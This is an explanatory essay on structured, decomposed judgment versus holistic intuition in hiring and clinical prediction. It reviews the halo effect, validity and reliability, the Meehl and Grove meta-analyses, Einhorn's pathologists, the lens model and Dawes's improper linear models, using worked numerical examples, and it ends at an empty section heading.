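# Structured Decomposed Judgment and Holistic Intuition in Expert Decisions

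## What decomposed and holistic judgment mean

Much professional work consists of judging cases, such as choosing among job applicants, estimating whether a treatment will help a psychiatric patient, or deciding whether to fund a young company. In a holistic judgment, the judge forms one overall verdict directly from all the evidence. In a decomposed judgment, the judge rates defined aspects of the case separately before reaching any overall verdict. Decision researchers generally see merit in breaking a judgment into parts, although *Increasing systematicity leads to better selection decisions* (Bäckström and Björklund, 2017) describes the issue as still controversial.

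### One hiring decision, made twice

A hotel manager is choosing between two final applicants for shift supervisor, Berg and Dahl. She talks with each of them for forty minutes about whatever comes up. Berg is warm, quick and well-spoken, while Dahl answers in short sentences. The manager then makes a holistic judgment, thinking over everything she has heard and read and concluding that Berg is the stronger applicant.

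Suppose she starts again and lists five requirements for the job. She asks both applicants the same questions about each requirement and scores each applicant on it from 1 to 5 before comparing them overall.

| Aspect | Berg | Dahl |
|---|---|---|
| Coaching staff | 2 | 4 |
| Staying calm under pressure | 3 | 4 |
| Speaking with guests | 5 | 2 |
| Planning rotas | 2 | 4 |
| Handling cash and bookings | 3 | 4 |
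| Sum | 15 | 18 |

Each score is a component rating. The manager adds them up, and this time Dahl gets the job. The case is invented, and it doesn't show whether Dahl is the better choice, because we could judge that only from his later work.

Her second attempt differs from her first at three stages. She gathered different evidence because she asked fixed questions. She then rated each aspect, which she had not done before, and added up the ratings instead of letting an overall view form in her head. An employer can change any one of these stages without changing the others.

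Most of the older research concerns the last stage. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish two ways of combining evidence. In clinical combination, a person weighs the evidence informally, alone or with colleagues; the term covers parole boards and admissions committees as well as clinics. In mechanical combination, a fixed rule, such as an equation, a table or a plain sum, produces the prediction. The rule can use subjective data, such as a skilled clinician's rating or a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn. Grove and Meehl complain that critics of formulas keep confusing the kind of data with the way of combining it. They also argue that a decision maker cannot always use both methods, because the two can disagree. If an equation predicts that an applicant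 will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school still has to admit or reject the applicant.

The rule for combining ratings can change how candidates rank even when the ratings stay the same. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) compares five hypothetical candidates for a middle-management post. Each has four scores on a five-point scale, from a cognitive ability test, a conscientiousness questionnaire, a biographical inventory and a structured interview (one with preset questions and answers scored separately on defined scales). With equal weights, candidate 4 has 13.5 points and candidate 2 has 13. If the employer doubles the weight of the ability test and the interview, candidate 2 leads candidate 4 by 20.5 to 19.5. Candidate 5 ranks first under both rules, but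 the decision maker in the example rates their overall impression of that candidate only 2.5 out of 5 and rates candidates 2 and 3 highest.

Mixed procedures are common. A committee can score five aspects separately and then reach a verdict through discussion, in which case the ratings are decomposed but the combination is clinical. A decision maker can also turn an overall impression into a number and add it to the sum as one more component, which Meijer and colleagues call mechanical synthesis.

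### Where a persuasive impression gets in

A persuasive impression is a favourable view that comes from presentation rather than from the quality the judge is trying to assess. Berg's fluency justifies a 5 for speaking with guests. If it also raises her score for planning rotas, the judge has formed a persuasive impression.

The trouble can start while the manager is still gathering evidence. Lovallo writes in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* that interviewers who take a candidate for an extrovert tend to ask questions that confirm it, and that such impressions form early, on little evidence, and change slowly. In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) ran experiments that included random interviews, designed to hold no valid information about the interviewee. Participants still formed confident impressions, and they preferred a random interview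 to none. Fixed questions help at this stage because the manager can no longer give Berg an easy conversation and Dahl a hard one, but they don't stop Berg from answering more charmingly.

The danger at the rating stage is the halo effect, in which one general impression influences the ratings of distinct aspects. Thorndike (1920), in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, found that ratings of employees' intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability at two large industrial corporations were correlated very highly and to very similar degrees. He concluded that the raters could not judge each quality separately from their general feeling about the person. Some of the correlation may have been real, since able people are often able in several ways, but its evenness across such different traits suggests a halo effect. Lovallo describes the same tendency among venture capitalists,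 who are inclined to think well of a management team after seeing an impressive product demonstration.

The remedy is to make separate ratings, each tied to its own evidence. A holistic verdict lacks this safeguard and can also leave out useful evidence. *A measurement perspective on affirmative action in U.S. medical education* cites a comparison by Hanson and colleagues in which holistic ratings of medical school applicants lost independent information in their files. Separate ratings may still influence one another, though, when one manager fills in all five boxes from memory of the same conversation.

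Even with five sober ratings, the manager can let her overall impression influence how she combines them, because she can decide after the fact that the job most needs whatever Berg does best. Vague words make this easier. Lovallo reports that at one venture capital firm, readers could take a word such as "strong" in a written assessment as support for a favourable impression or as a sign of doubt, depending on the view they had already formed. Poor evidence can also reduce the influence of good evidence at this stage, which Dana and colleagues call dilution. Their participants predicted students' grades for a semester. According to Scientific American, those who interviewed the student as well as seeing the student's grade average predicted less accurately than those who did no interview.

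A formula guards against errors in combining the ratings, provided that someone sets the weights before meeting the applicants, but it doesn't correct errors in the ratings themselves. Suppose Berg's charm adds one point to each of her scores except speaking, where she already has the maximum. Her total rises from 15 to 19 and she beats Dahl's 18, even though the formula is applied as the manager intended.

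### Validity, reliability and two kinds of error

Several terms recur in the research, and the hotel can illustrate all of them.

- *Validity* is the correlation between a judgment and the outcome, meaning the later fact that the judge is trying to predict. Example: supervisors who scored higher at the interview also perform better a year later.
- *Reliability* is how far repeated or independent judgments of the same case agree. Example: two managers interview Dahl separately and both give him 4 for coaching.
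- *Random error* varies unpredictably from one rating to the next. Example: the manager mishears one answer and gives Dahl 3 for planning instead of 4.
- *Shared error* pushes several component ratings of a case in the same direction. Example: the manager is in a bad mood when she meets Dahl, and all five of his scores come out too low.
- The *halo effect* is one source of shared error. Example: Berg's warm manner lifts her score for handling cash.

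How much an employer gains by averaging several ratings depends on how much of their error is random and how much is shared. Suppose the error in each rating is *s* + *e*, where *s* is the same for every aspect of the case and *e* is a fresh random error each time. The average error over *k* ratings is then *s* plus the mean of the *k* random errors. If the random errors are independent and each has variance σ², their mean has variance σ²/*k*, so averaging five ratings cuts the random variance to a fifth. The shared error *s* stays the same however many aspects the manager rates.

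Agreement between raters does not reveal shared error either. If two managers both overrate Berg because of her manner, they will give her similar scores, and their reliability will look excellent. Low reliability is still a problem, and Lovallo reports that when organisations check, the evaluations of supposedly interchangeable professionals often differ by 50% or more. But high reliability proves little about accuracy. *A meta-analytic perspective on the valid use of subjective human judgement* describes mechanical combination as perfectly reliable, because the same inputs always give the same result, whereas clinical combination contains rater error. A mechanical rule can still use irrelevant information, and when its inputs are human ratings, the raters' errors pass into the total.

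### What a correlation of .2 or .4 buys

Validity runs from 0, for a judgment unrelated to the outcome, to 1, for perfect prediction. A negative value means that higher ratings tend to go with worse outcomes. Even the best hiring methods predict future performance far from perfectly, as Meijer and colleagues observe, so the practical comparison is often between two modest correlations.

Wuensch (2015), in *CL: The Common Language Effect Size Statistic*, gives a conversion, due to Dunlap, that makes such numbers easier to picture. Take two candidates at random and choose the one with the higher rating. The chance that this candidate also turns out better is

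1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π,

where *r* is the validity and the arcsine is in radians. With *r* = 0 the chance is 50%, a coin toss. With *r* = .2 it is 56%, and with *r* = .4 it is 63%. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, arrive at the same 63% from a correlation of .4 between the heights of fathers and sons: a man whose father is taller than average has a 63% chance of being taller than average himself. The conversion assumes that ratings and outcomes together follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve.

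An employer who raises validity from .2 to .4 therefore makes about seven more correct choices in every hundred such pairs. That gain is worth having across a large organisation, but no manager would notice it from a handful of hires, which helps to explain how people can stay confident in a weak method for years.

These figures are averages over random pairs, so the chance for two particular candidates depends on the gap between their scores. On the same assumptions, with a validity of .4, a candidate who scores two standard deviations above a rival has about a 73% chance of being the better one. If the gap is a quarter of a standard deviation, the chance is about 53%. Nearly equal totals therefore barely help an employer choose between two finalists, however carefully the employer scored them.

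### Three positions

Grove and Meehl hold that a fixed rule should combine the evidence wherever one is available, because such rules have nearly always predicted as well as clinicians or better in comparative studies. Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, who devised the mediating assessments protocol (MAP), want experts to rate the key aspects independently before forming an overall verdict, which can draw on intuition. Defenders of holistic judgment reply that experienced practitioners recognise patterns across a whole case that separate ratings break up, so their direct verdicts deserve trust.

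Advocates of formulas and of MAP largely agree on how to reach the separate ratings but disagree about who or what should combine them. Defenders of holistic judgment doubt the value of the separate ratings themselves. Their case depends on the setting. Meijer and colleagues explain that skilled intuition rests on recognition, and that people acquire it only where the available cues predict outcomes well and they have an opportunity to learn from results. They argue that personnel selection meets neither condition, because feedback is often late, incomplete or missing.

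### What would count as resisting persuasion

The claim that decomposed judgment works better may mean that it predicts outcomes better, that raters agree more when they use it, or that a persuasive presentation sways them less. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Predictions can improve because averaging removes random error, even if a candidate's charm still affects ratings as much as before. Raters can also agree more because the candidate charms them all equally.

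Testing resistance takes an experiment in which presentation and real quality vary independently, so that some weak candidates present themselves well and some strong ones badly. The verdict can then be written as

verdict = *a* + *b* × quality + *c* × presentation + error.

A decomposed procedure resists persuasion better than a holistic one if presentation affects the verdict less (*c* is smaller) and real quality affects it at least as much (*b* is no smaller). Without the condition on *b*, a rater who gives everyone 3 out of 5 would count as resistant, even though those scores can't separate strong candidates from weak ones. For example, if a step up in quality adds 1.0 point to the verdict under holistic judgment and a polished delivery adds 0.8, a procedure that changes these effects to 1.0 and 0.3 is more resistant. A procedure that changes them to 0.4 and 0.3 has mostly narrowed the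 range of scores, and a polished weak candidate will overtake a plain strong one nearly as easily as before.

The experimenter also has to define in advance what counts as mere presentation. Fluent speech is partly a qualification for a hotel supervisor, so a procedure that ignored it would miss part of what makes a candidate good.

Bäckström and Björklund ran an experiment with much of the necessary structure. Their participants, mostly students, chose among twelve applicants for a supervisor's job at a furnishing store. Each applicant had a CV and a photograph, and six of the photographs showed attractive people and six unattractive ones. Every photograph appeared with every CV across the experiment, so looks and competence were independent. One group of participants read only a short advertisement for the job, and another read a full job description. A third group read the description,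 analyzed what the job required, and rated each applicant on six criteria, and the computer displayed the average.

The first study, with 256 participants, compared the job-relevant competence of the applicants people selected with that of the applicants they passed over. The difference was barely significant in the advertisement group, 0.78 standard deviations with the job description, and 1.41 with the full set of tools. These results bear on *b*, the response to real quality, though competence here meant a fit that the experimenters had written into the CVs, not later performance. To estimate *c*, one would compare how much the attractive photographs raised an applicant's chances in each group. Participants with the full set of tools had the job analysis, the separate ratings and the computed average together, so their advantage cannot be credited to the separate ratings alone.

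## The case for combining evidence by formula

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, made the case for formulas in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. William Grove and Nathan Kuncel have since supported it with larger collections of studies. All three would still have experts observe and record the evidence, because a formula can't notice that a patient has become withdrawn or judge how an applicant handled a hard question. They object to the usual next step, in which the same expert combines the evidence mentally to make a prediction. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) write in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* that people collect information effectively but appear less effective at combining several pieces of it into a final decision.

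### Meehl's ground rules

Comparisons between experts and formulas go back at least to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess published the parole outcomes of 3,000 offenders from three Illinois prisons. Burgess listed 21 facts about each offender, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted the ones that experts considered favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. Grove and Meehl report that the psychiatrists were slightly more accurate than the tally at predicting success and much less accurate at predicting failure. The psychiatrists also left a sizable share of the cases undecided, while the tally gave a prediction for everyone.

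Researchers can easily make such a contest unfair by accident. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, restate the two most important ground rules from Meehl's book. The expert and the formula should work from exactly the same data, because otherwise one may win just by having better information. The researcher must also guard against overfitting. An equation fitted to a hundred cases picks up chance patterns in them, so it looks more accurate on those cases than it will on the next hundred. Researchers can deal with this by testing the equation on new cases (cross-validation), fixing equal weights in advance, or using so many cases that chance patterns hardly matter.

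Meehl had about twenty studies to review in 1954. He scored one in the clinicians' favor, but it contained a statistical error and should have counted as a tie. In all the others, the formula did as well as the clinicians or better.

Many researchers broke the first rule, usually by giving the expert more information. In a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, an equation predicted college freshmen's grades from an aptitude test and their high school record. The counselors who predicted the same grades had both of those, plus an interviewer's notes, interest and personality scores, further tests and an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies. They then interviewed the student themselves. The two methods did about equally well for women, but for men the equation's predictions correlated .45 with later grades, compared with .35 for the counselors'.

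A result like Sarbin's is informative because the formula outperformed the experts with less information. If an expert who has more information than the formula does better, the result doesn't show whether the expert combined the evidence better or just knew something extra. Dawes and colleagues find this ambiguity in the medical studies that went against formulas. In one of them, a critical care doctor predicted better than APACHE-II, a scoring system for intensive care patients, but the doctor had also examined the patients and taken their histories. A later version, APACHE-III, did better than such doctors at predicting who would survive to leave hospital. Where both sides had the same data, Dawes and colleagues found that the results uniformly favoured formulas.

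Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia is the early study that best fits the proposed division of labour. Clinicians filled in a 30-item scale from each patient's social history and psychiatric examination. Some items were close to plain fact, such as how long the psychosis had lasted. Others were highly interpretive, such as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character in the Freudian sense. None was a test score, and most relied on the kind of judgment that psychiatrists make every day. The weights came from a reading of earlier studies, not from the data at hand. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for about 90% of the patients who went into remission, compared with about 52% for the psychiatric staff. Among those who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. Across all five outcome groups, 343 patients in total, they were roughly 81% and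 45%. The staff probably had an advantage, since a staff meeting also judged the outcomes of treatment.

### Three meta-analyses

Meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many studies, replaced this kind of case-by-case scoring. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), an analysis that Grove and Meehl had already described in 1996, pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. These contained 617 comparisons, on subjects from medical diagnosis to parole violation and the bankruptcy of firms. Each study had to test both methods on the same individuals and measure the accuracy of each. The formula could use some or all of the clinician's information, but no other information. The team also excluded comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict the difficult cases, as Burgess's psychiatrists could, while the formula had to predict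 them all.

On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, they clearly beat the clinicians in 33% to 47% of studies and clearly lost in 6% to 16%. The 47% and 6% figures, the most favourable to formulas, come from Grove and Meehl's own tally of 64 studies for the formula, 8 for the clinician and 64 ties. They counted a win as clear if the gap was at least as large as that between hit rates of 60% and 50%, or correlations of .57 and .50.

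Grove and Meehl would count the ties in favour of the formula because it usually costs less. Meehl once estimated that deciding by case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. That may be a good reason to use formulas, but it doesn't make them more accurate. Their case is stronger on the eight studies that favoured clinicians, which came from no single field or profession and so don't point to a kind of problem where clinicians reliably do better. If the two methods were equally good, clear wins should also have split about evenly, but formulas won 64 and clinicians won 8. Neither years of experience nor professional training made any real difference to how clinicians fared.

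*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) focused on mental health practitioners and drew 92 effect sizes from 67 studies spanning 56 years. Statistical methods were somewhat more accurate overall, and 13% more accurate in the most stringent sample, which included 48 of the effect sizes. The size of the advantage varied with the type of prediction, the setting, the formula and the amount of information available to the clinician and the formula. Grove and colleagues had found that formulas were consistently superior across tasks and judges, so the two teams agree that formulas are more accurate but disagree about how much circumstances matter. Their results are not fully independent, because they searched much of the same literature.

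An accuracy figure can also hide a difference in caution. A doctor who sends every doubtful patient for treatment misses few illnesses but raises many false alarms, while a rule with a higher cut-off misses more illnesses and raises fewer false alarms. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) attributes the differences it found between rules and doctors to such cut-offs, and concludes that the better method for a given condition depends on the benefits of correct diagnoses and the harms of false ones. Burgess's psychiatrists did well on successes and badly on failures, perhaps partly because they predicted success more readily than his tally did. Correlations with a graded outcome avoid most of this problem because they don't depend on a cut-off.

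Kuncel and colleagues used correlations to measure how well each method predicted success at work or in education. They searched for studies up to 2008 that applied both methods to the same evidence, or to evidence matched as closely as possible without giving the formula more, and found 17 studies with 25 samples. They excluded equations built by checking predictors against the outcomes and keeping only those that worked. For equations with fitted weights, they corrected the correlations for overfitting in two ways. The milder correction estimates how well the equation would do if its users kept refining the weights with new data. The stricter one assumes that an employer applies the weights from one sample unchanged to the next.

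| Outcome | Samples | Formula, milder correction | Formula, stricter correction | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | .44 | .40 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | .42 | .36 | .36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | .31 | .31 | .16 |
| Grade average | 6 | .58 | .56 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | .47 | .46 | .46 |

The formula's lead disappears for two of the five outcomes under the stricter correction, though the experts don't overtake it on either. The result for training rests on only 188 people. The lead remains for job performance. Kuncel and colleagues describe it as an improvement of more than 50%, which is correct if the formula's .44 is compared with the experts' .28, but the improvement is 43% if the formula's figure is .40. Given random pairs of candidates, the experts would pick the better one about 59% of the time and the formula 63% to 65%, so an employer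 who switched to the formula would make four to six more correct choices in every hundred.

Some of the samples show why these corrections are needed. In one, with 35 people, a regression on interviews, exercises, tests and biographical data reached an uncorrected correlation with job performance of .78, against .35 for the assessors. An equation with that many predictors and so few people will always fit its own data well. Five of the nine job performance samples avoid this problem because the researchers gave each score equal weight, so there were no weights to overfit. In all five, the formula's correlation with performance was higher than the assessors', by .07 to .12.

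Before any correction, experts predicted better than the formula in only one of the 25 samples, a 1964 study of 38 graduate students. Faculty ratings correlated .74 with later academic achievement, compared with .54 for the formula, but the faculty could also see a measure of earlier achievement that the formula didn't use.

The measured gap may be too large or too small. The largest comparison paired a formula from one meta-analysis with experts' ratings from another, and Kuncel and colleagues concede that the formula and the experts may not have had the same information. They gave this comparison only the weight of an ordinary sample. They could not correct for unreliable performance ratings or for the fact that employers observe only the people they hire. Both problems tend to make correlations look smaller, so they may also have shrunk the gap.

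### Einhorn's pathologists

Averages like these don't show what the experts knew. Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, then a usually fatal cancer, gives a better idea because the same doctors supplied both the formula's inputs and the overall judgment it was compared with. Pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients, rated each slide on nine features they considered relevant to the disease's severity, and gave an overall severity rating. Einhorn then compared both kinds of rating with how long the patients lived.

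The overall ratings showed almost no relation to survival. The nine features did predict survival when Einhorn combined them statistically, although Dawes and colleagues call the relationship modest. The doctors had evidently seen and recorded useful information in the slides, but lost it when they formed their overall ratings. Rating the features themselves was not enough to make their overall judgments predictive.

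With nine predictors, a regression could have found some relationship by chance. Dawes and colleagues report that Einhorn first developed his formulas and then validated them against survival. Later in the chapter they use "validation" to mean testing a formula on data other than those that produced it, so by their account he did cross-validate. The study followed the rule that both methods use the same information less closely, because the doctors could see everything on the slide, including features that none of the nine scales captured. That extra information should have helped them.

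The study applies more narrowly than its fame suggests. Einhorn asked the doctors to judge how severe the disease looked, which isn't quite the same as forecasting survival time. Slides also leave out much of what determines a patient's prospects. In *Hodgkin's Disease*, Colby, Hoppe and Warnke (1982) analysed 659 patients at Stanford and found that age, stage of disease and treatment were relatively more important than what the pathologists saw under the microscope. Several slide features were still related to relapse-free survival, but only a few remained significant in the combined analysis. This helps explain why even the formula did only modestly well with slides alone, but not why the doctors' verdicts did worse than their own ratings.

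### How the information gets lost

Psychologists have a way of taking such a loss apart, the lens model, which they owe to Egon Brunswik. It treats each piece of evidence as a cue and fits two equations to the same cues. One predicts the outcome, and the other predicts what the expert will say. The expert's validity then equals

*G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²).

*R*ₑ is how well the first equation predicts the outcome, which is the best that a weighted sum of these cues can do. *R*ₛ is how closely the second equation matches the expert's verdicts, so it falls when the expert weights the cues differently from case to case. *G* is the correlation between the two equations' predictions, and it falls when the expert's usual weights are poor. *C* covers what the two equations leave out, and it is positive if the expert's departures from a weighted sum tend to be right.

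Suppose a weighted sum could reach a validity of .44, the figure for job performance after the milder correction. Suppose also that the expert's usual weights are quite good, with *G* at .9, and that *R*ₛ is .7 and *C* is zero. The expert's validity would be .9 × .44 × .7, or about .28. I invented these values for *G* and *R*ₛ, and other pairs would give the same result. But they show that an expert with sensible priorities can lose over a third of the available validity, mostly through inconsistency. The hotel manager would be inconsistent in this way if she gave great weight to Berg's previous job and hardly any to Dahl's.

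An expert may have good reason to weigh the same fact differently in two cases, and if so, *C* should be clearly above zero. Kuncel and colleagues cite Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis of lens model studies, in which *C* was typically zero or very small. Dawes and colleagues also conclude that only the part of a judgment that a weighted sum can reproduce is related to accuracy. The meta-analysis averages over many experts and tasks, so particular experts may still have something to add. But given this result, an employer can't assume that a departure from the usual weights reflects insight.

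Kuncel and colleagues think low reliability is the most likely reason for the experts' lower validities, and suggest averaging the judgments of several raters. If they are right, much of the formula's advantage comes from removing random error, which improves prediction but has no bearing on persuasion.

In a popular article, *In hiring, algorithms beat instinct* (2014), Kuncel, Klieger and Ones reported that people who make hiring decisions get distracted by irrelevant information and by applicants' remarks. The meta-analysis of the year before made a weaker claim, that assessors might be giving too much weight to an applicant's personality or demeanour, and called for research on it. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively less well when the evidence included a clinical interview. This fits the idea that a person's manner misleads judges, but the interview may instead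 have diluted better evidence. None of these meta-analyses separated patients or applicants who made a good impression from those who did not.

Experts might learn to weight evidence better with practice if they knew how their predictions turned out, but often they don't. Dawes and colleagues describe a study by John Carroll and others of parole decisions in Pennsylvania, where the board made 743 final decisions and followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one. An interviewer who advises against parole doesn't find out how the prisoner would have behaved if released. Grove and Meehl add that people remember the predictions that came true and forget the others, so experts may draw the wrong lesson even from the feedback they get.

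Carroll's team followed the released prisoners for a year, and about a quarter of them failed on parole. The interviewers' ratings predicted none of the outcomes; their highest correlation was .06. An equation using the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules predicted weakly, with a correlation of .22. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the interviewers because their recommendations had decided who got out, so many of the prisoners they thought most dangerous were probably not in the follow-up.

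Dawes and colleagues report that, in the few settings where researchers have shown experts a formula's answer and let them adjust it, the experts did worse than the formula alone. Hal Arkes and two colleagues asked people to pick past winners of an American baseball award and told them that in 70% of cases the winner came from the team that had finished higher. Applying that rule every time would have produced 14 right answers. People who knew little about baseball averaged fewer than 14, and people who knew a lot did even worse, apparently because they used the rule less often. Meehl allowed that an expert should overrule a formula in the rare cases where it lacks a decisive fact, but the baseball experts overruled theirs far more freely than that.

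### Errors that reach the formula

Researchers in this literature gave experts and formulas much the same evidence and compared how well each combined it. They did not ask whether the evidence was sound, and a formula offers little protection if it wasn't. If charm raises every component rating equally, as it nearly did for Berg, a weighted average rises by the same amount whichever ratings count most. Weights fitted to past outcomes can do a little better. If interview ratings have predicted poorly, the regression will give them less influence than, say, test scores. But it will do so for every applicant alike, because the ratings don't show who charmed the interviewer.

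The claim that people code evidence well needs some care for the same reason. Dawes and colleagues admit that it isn't always clear where coding stops and combining begins, since a person has already processed nearly everything that goes into a formula. Counting convictions takes hardly any judgment, but to score "assaultive potential" the Pennsylvania interviewers had to weigh a prisoner's record, behaviour and answers against each other. Among parolees convicted of new crimes, that score correlated .27 with the seriousness of the crime, while a yes-or-no record of past heroin use correlated .45. An employer who asks for a single score on "leadership" is likewise asking the interviewer to combine a lot of evidence informally before the formula is applied.

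## Why crude linear models work

In five of the nine job performance samples that Kuncel and colleagues collected, the formula that beat the assessors was a plain sum of the scores. This is harder to explain than the success of a regression, because the assessors could give more weight to the scores that mattered most, while the sum weighted them all equally. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gathered the evidence that such crude rules work and supplied much of the explanation. Robyn Dawes, then a psychologist at the University of Oregon, also thought experts were better at choosing evidence than at combining it, but he added that combining it is easy and that almost any fixed set of weights will do.

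### Four ways to set the weights

A linear model multiplies each piece of evidence, or predictor, by a weight and adds up the results. Dawes calls the model proper if its weights are chosen to fit known outcomes as closely as possible, and improper if they are chosen any other way.

- *Fitted weights* come from a regression on past cases whose outcomes are known. These are the proper ones.
- *Equal weights* give every predictor the same influence, so the model is a plain sum.
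- *Random weights* come from a computer that draws each number by chance. A person fixes only the direction, for example that higher test scores count in an applicant's favour.
- *Judge-derived weights* come from a regression that predicts what a particular judge will say, with no reference to outcomes.

Before using equal or random weights, one has to standardize the predictors by subtracting each predictor's average from its scores and dividing by its standard deviation. A score of 1 then means one standard deviation above average on any predictor.

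A physician once asked Dawes whether a crude linear model could predict how well the physician and his wife got along. Dawes proposed subtracting the couple's rate of arguments from their rate of lovemaking. Among 27 people in Oregon who kept count of both, this difference correlated .40 with how happy they said they were as a couple, although neither count was a significant predictor by itself. A replication with 28 couples in Texas found a correlation of .81. Dawes suspected that this figure was so high because those couples rated their happiness after counting.

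### Five data sets

Dawes compared the different weights with human judges on five sets of data. In the first, 29 clinical psychologists used eleven scores from a personality questionnaire to predict whether 861 psychiatric patients would later be diagnosed with psychosis or neurosis. In the next two, 80 graduate students at Illinois and then 41 at Oregon predicted the first-year grades of 90 psychology students from ten facts about each, such as aptitude scores and ratings by peers. The fourth set covered 111 graduate students in Dawes's own department, whose teachers rated them in 1969. The judges were the admissions committee, and the predictors were an admission test, the undergraduate grade average and the selectivity of the student's college. In the fifth, a laboratory task, people estimated the "value" of ellipses that differed in size, shape and greyness.

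| Prediction | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Fitted weights, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Later faculty ratings | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
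| Value of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – | .97 |

Each figure for random weights is an average over 10,000 sets of weights. Equal weights did better than the judges in every row, and random weights did at least as well as the judges.

The gap is widest for the faculty ratings. For a random pair of students, a validity of .19 means picking the better one 56% of the time, and .48 means 66%. But the committee's .19 comes from only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale slightly from year to year. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −.24 to .56, so the committee may have predicted as well as the sum did. The rows on grades include far more judgments, but the judges were students with no experience of admissions. The psychiatric diagnoses are therefore the better test of trained people. There, the sum was only .06 ahead of the average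 clinician, and 5 of the 29 clinicians did better than the sum.

None of the 29 did better than the regression, which at .46 also clearly beat the equal weights. For grades and faculty ratings, however, equal weights predicted new cases better than fitted ones. This difference is mostly due to the amount of data. According to Dawes, fitted weights overtake equal ones at 15 or 20 cases per predictor. The grades study had nine, and the accuracy of its fitted weights dropped from .69 on the original cases to .57 on new ones. The psychiatric study had 78 per predictor and lost no accuracy on new cases. Equal weights are therefore a good choice when data are scarce, but an employer with thousands of records should probably fit the weights.

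Sometimes nobody can fit a linear model's weights because there is no measured outcome to fit them to. Dawes's example is a graduate school that wants students who will flourish professionally, which it could not measure for at least twenty years even if it knew how. The school can still weight its predictors equally, but without a measured outcome it cannot check how well their sum predicts.

### What adding does to validity

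The validity of an equal-weight sum depends on how well each predictor does alone and on how much the predictors overlap. Take *m* standardized predictors with validities *r*₁ to *r*ₘ, and let *r* be the average correlation between pairs of them. Because everything is standardized, the covariance of the sum with the outcome is just *r*₁ + … + *r*ₘ. The variance of the sum has two parts. Each predictor contributes its own variance of 1, which makes *m*, and each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs contributes *r* on average. A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, and the outcome's is 1, so the validity of the sum is

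(*r*₁ + … + *r*ₘ) / √(*m* + *m*(*m* − 1)*r*).

Suppose an employer has three predictors, each with a validity of .30. If they correlate .20 with one another, their sum has a validity of .90/√4.2, or .44. If they correlate .80, the validity of the sum is .90/√7.8, or .32, hardly better than that of one predictor alone. However many more predictors of this second kind the employer adds, the validity never passes .30/√.80, or about .34, which is less than the .39 that just two predictors correlating .20 would give.

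An employer learns most from different kinds of evidence, such as a work sample and a record of past performance. Five ratings that one manager makes after one conversation may overlap so much that they add little to a single rating, especially if the candidate's charm influenced them all.

The same formula explains why equal weights predict better than random weights do on average in every row of Dawes's table. Averaging several predictors that all correlate positively with the outcome gives a higher validity than the average of their validities, because the denominator is smaller than *m* whenever *r* is below 1. Each random weighting is a predictor of this kind. Averaging ten thousand of them cancels the chance differences and leaves roughly equal weights.

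### Why the exact weights matter so little

Suppose two people disagree about how to weight two uncorrelated, standardized predictors, X and Y. One ranks applicants by X + 2Y and the other by 2X + Y. The covariance of their totals is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, and each total has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so the totals correlate 4/5, or .80. They will put most applicants in much the same order. If X and Y correlate .50, as grades and test scores might, the totals correlate .93.

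Equal weights split the difference between the two views. X + Y correlates .95 with either total when the predictors are uncorrelated.

These correlations determine how much accuracy is lost. If the best possible weights give a validity of *R*, any other weights give *R* multiplied by the correlation between the two weighted totals. This is because the regression's errors are uncorrelated with every predictor, so another total can predict the outcome only through its correlation with the best one. Suppose the best weights are 2 and 1 and give a validity of .50. Equal weights then give .47, and reversing the weights still gives .40. In Dawes's faculty data, equal weights gave a validity of .48, compared with .54 for the best weights. For the psychiatric patients, they gave .34 compared with .46, a loss of about a quarter, so equal weights work less well when there are eleven predictors and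 some should count far more than others.

Dawes borrows the term "flat maximum" to describe how slowly accuracy changes near the best weights. Whether coaching counts for 25% or 35% therefore makes little difference to who gets the job. Candidates who are nearly level may still swap places, as two of Meijer and colleagues' hypothetical managers did.

### When a plain sum goes wrong

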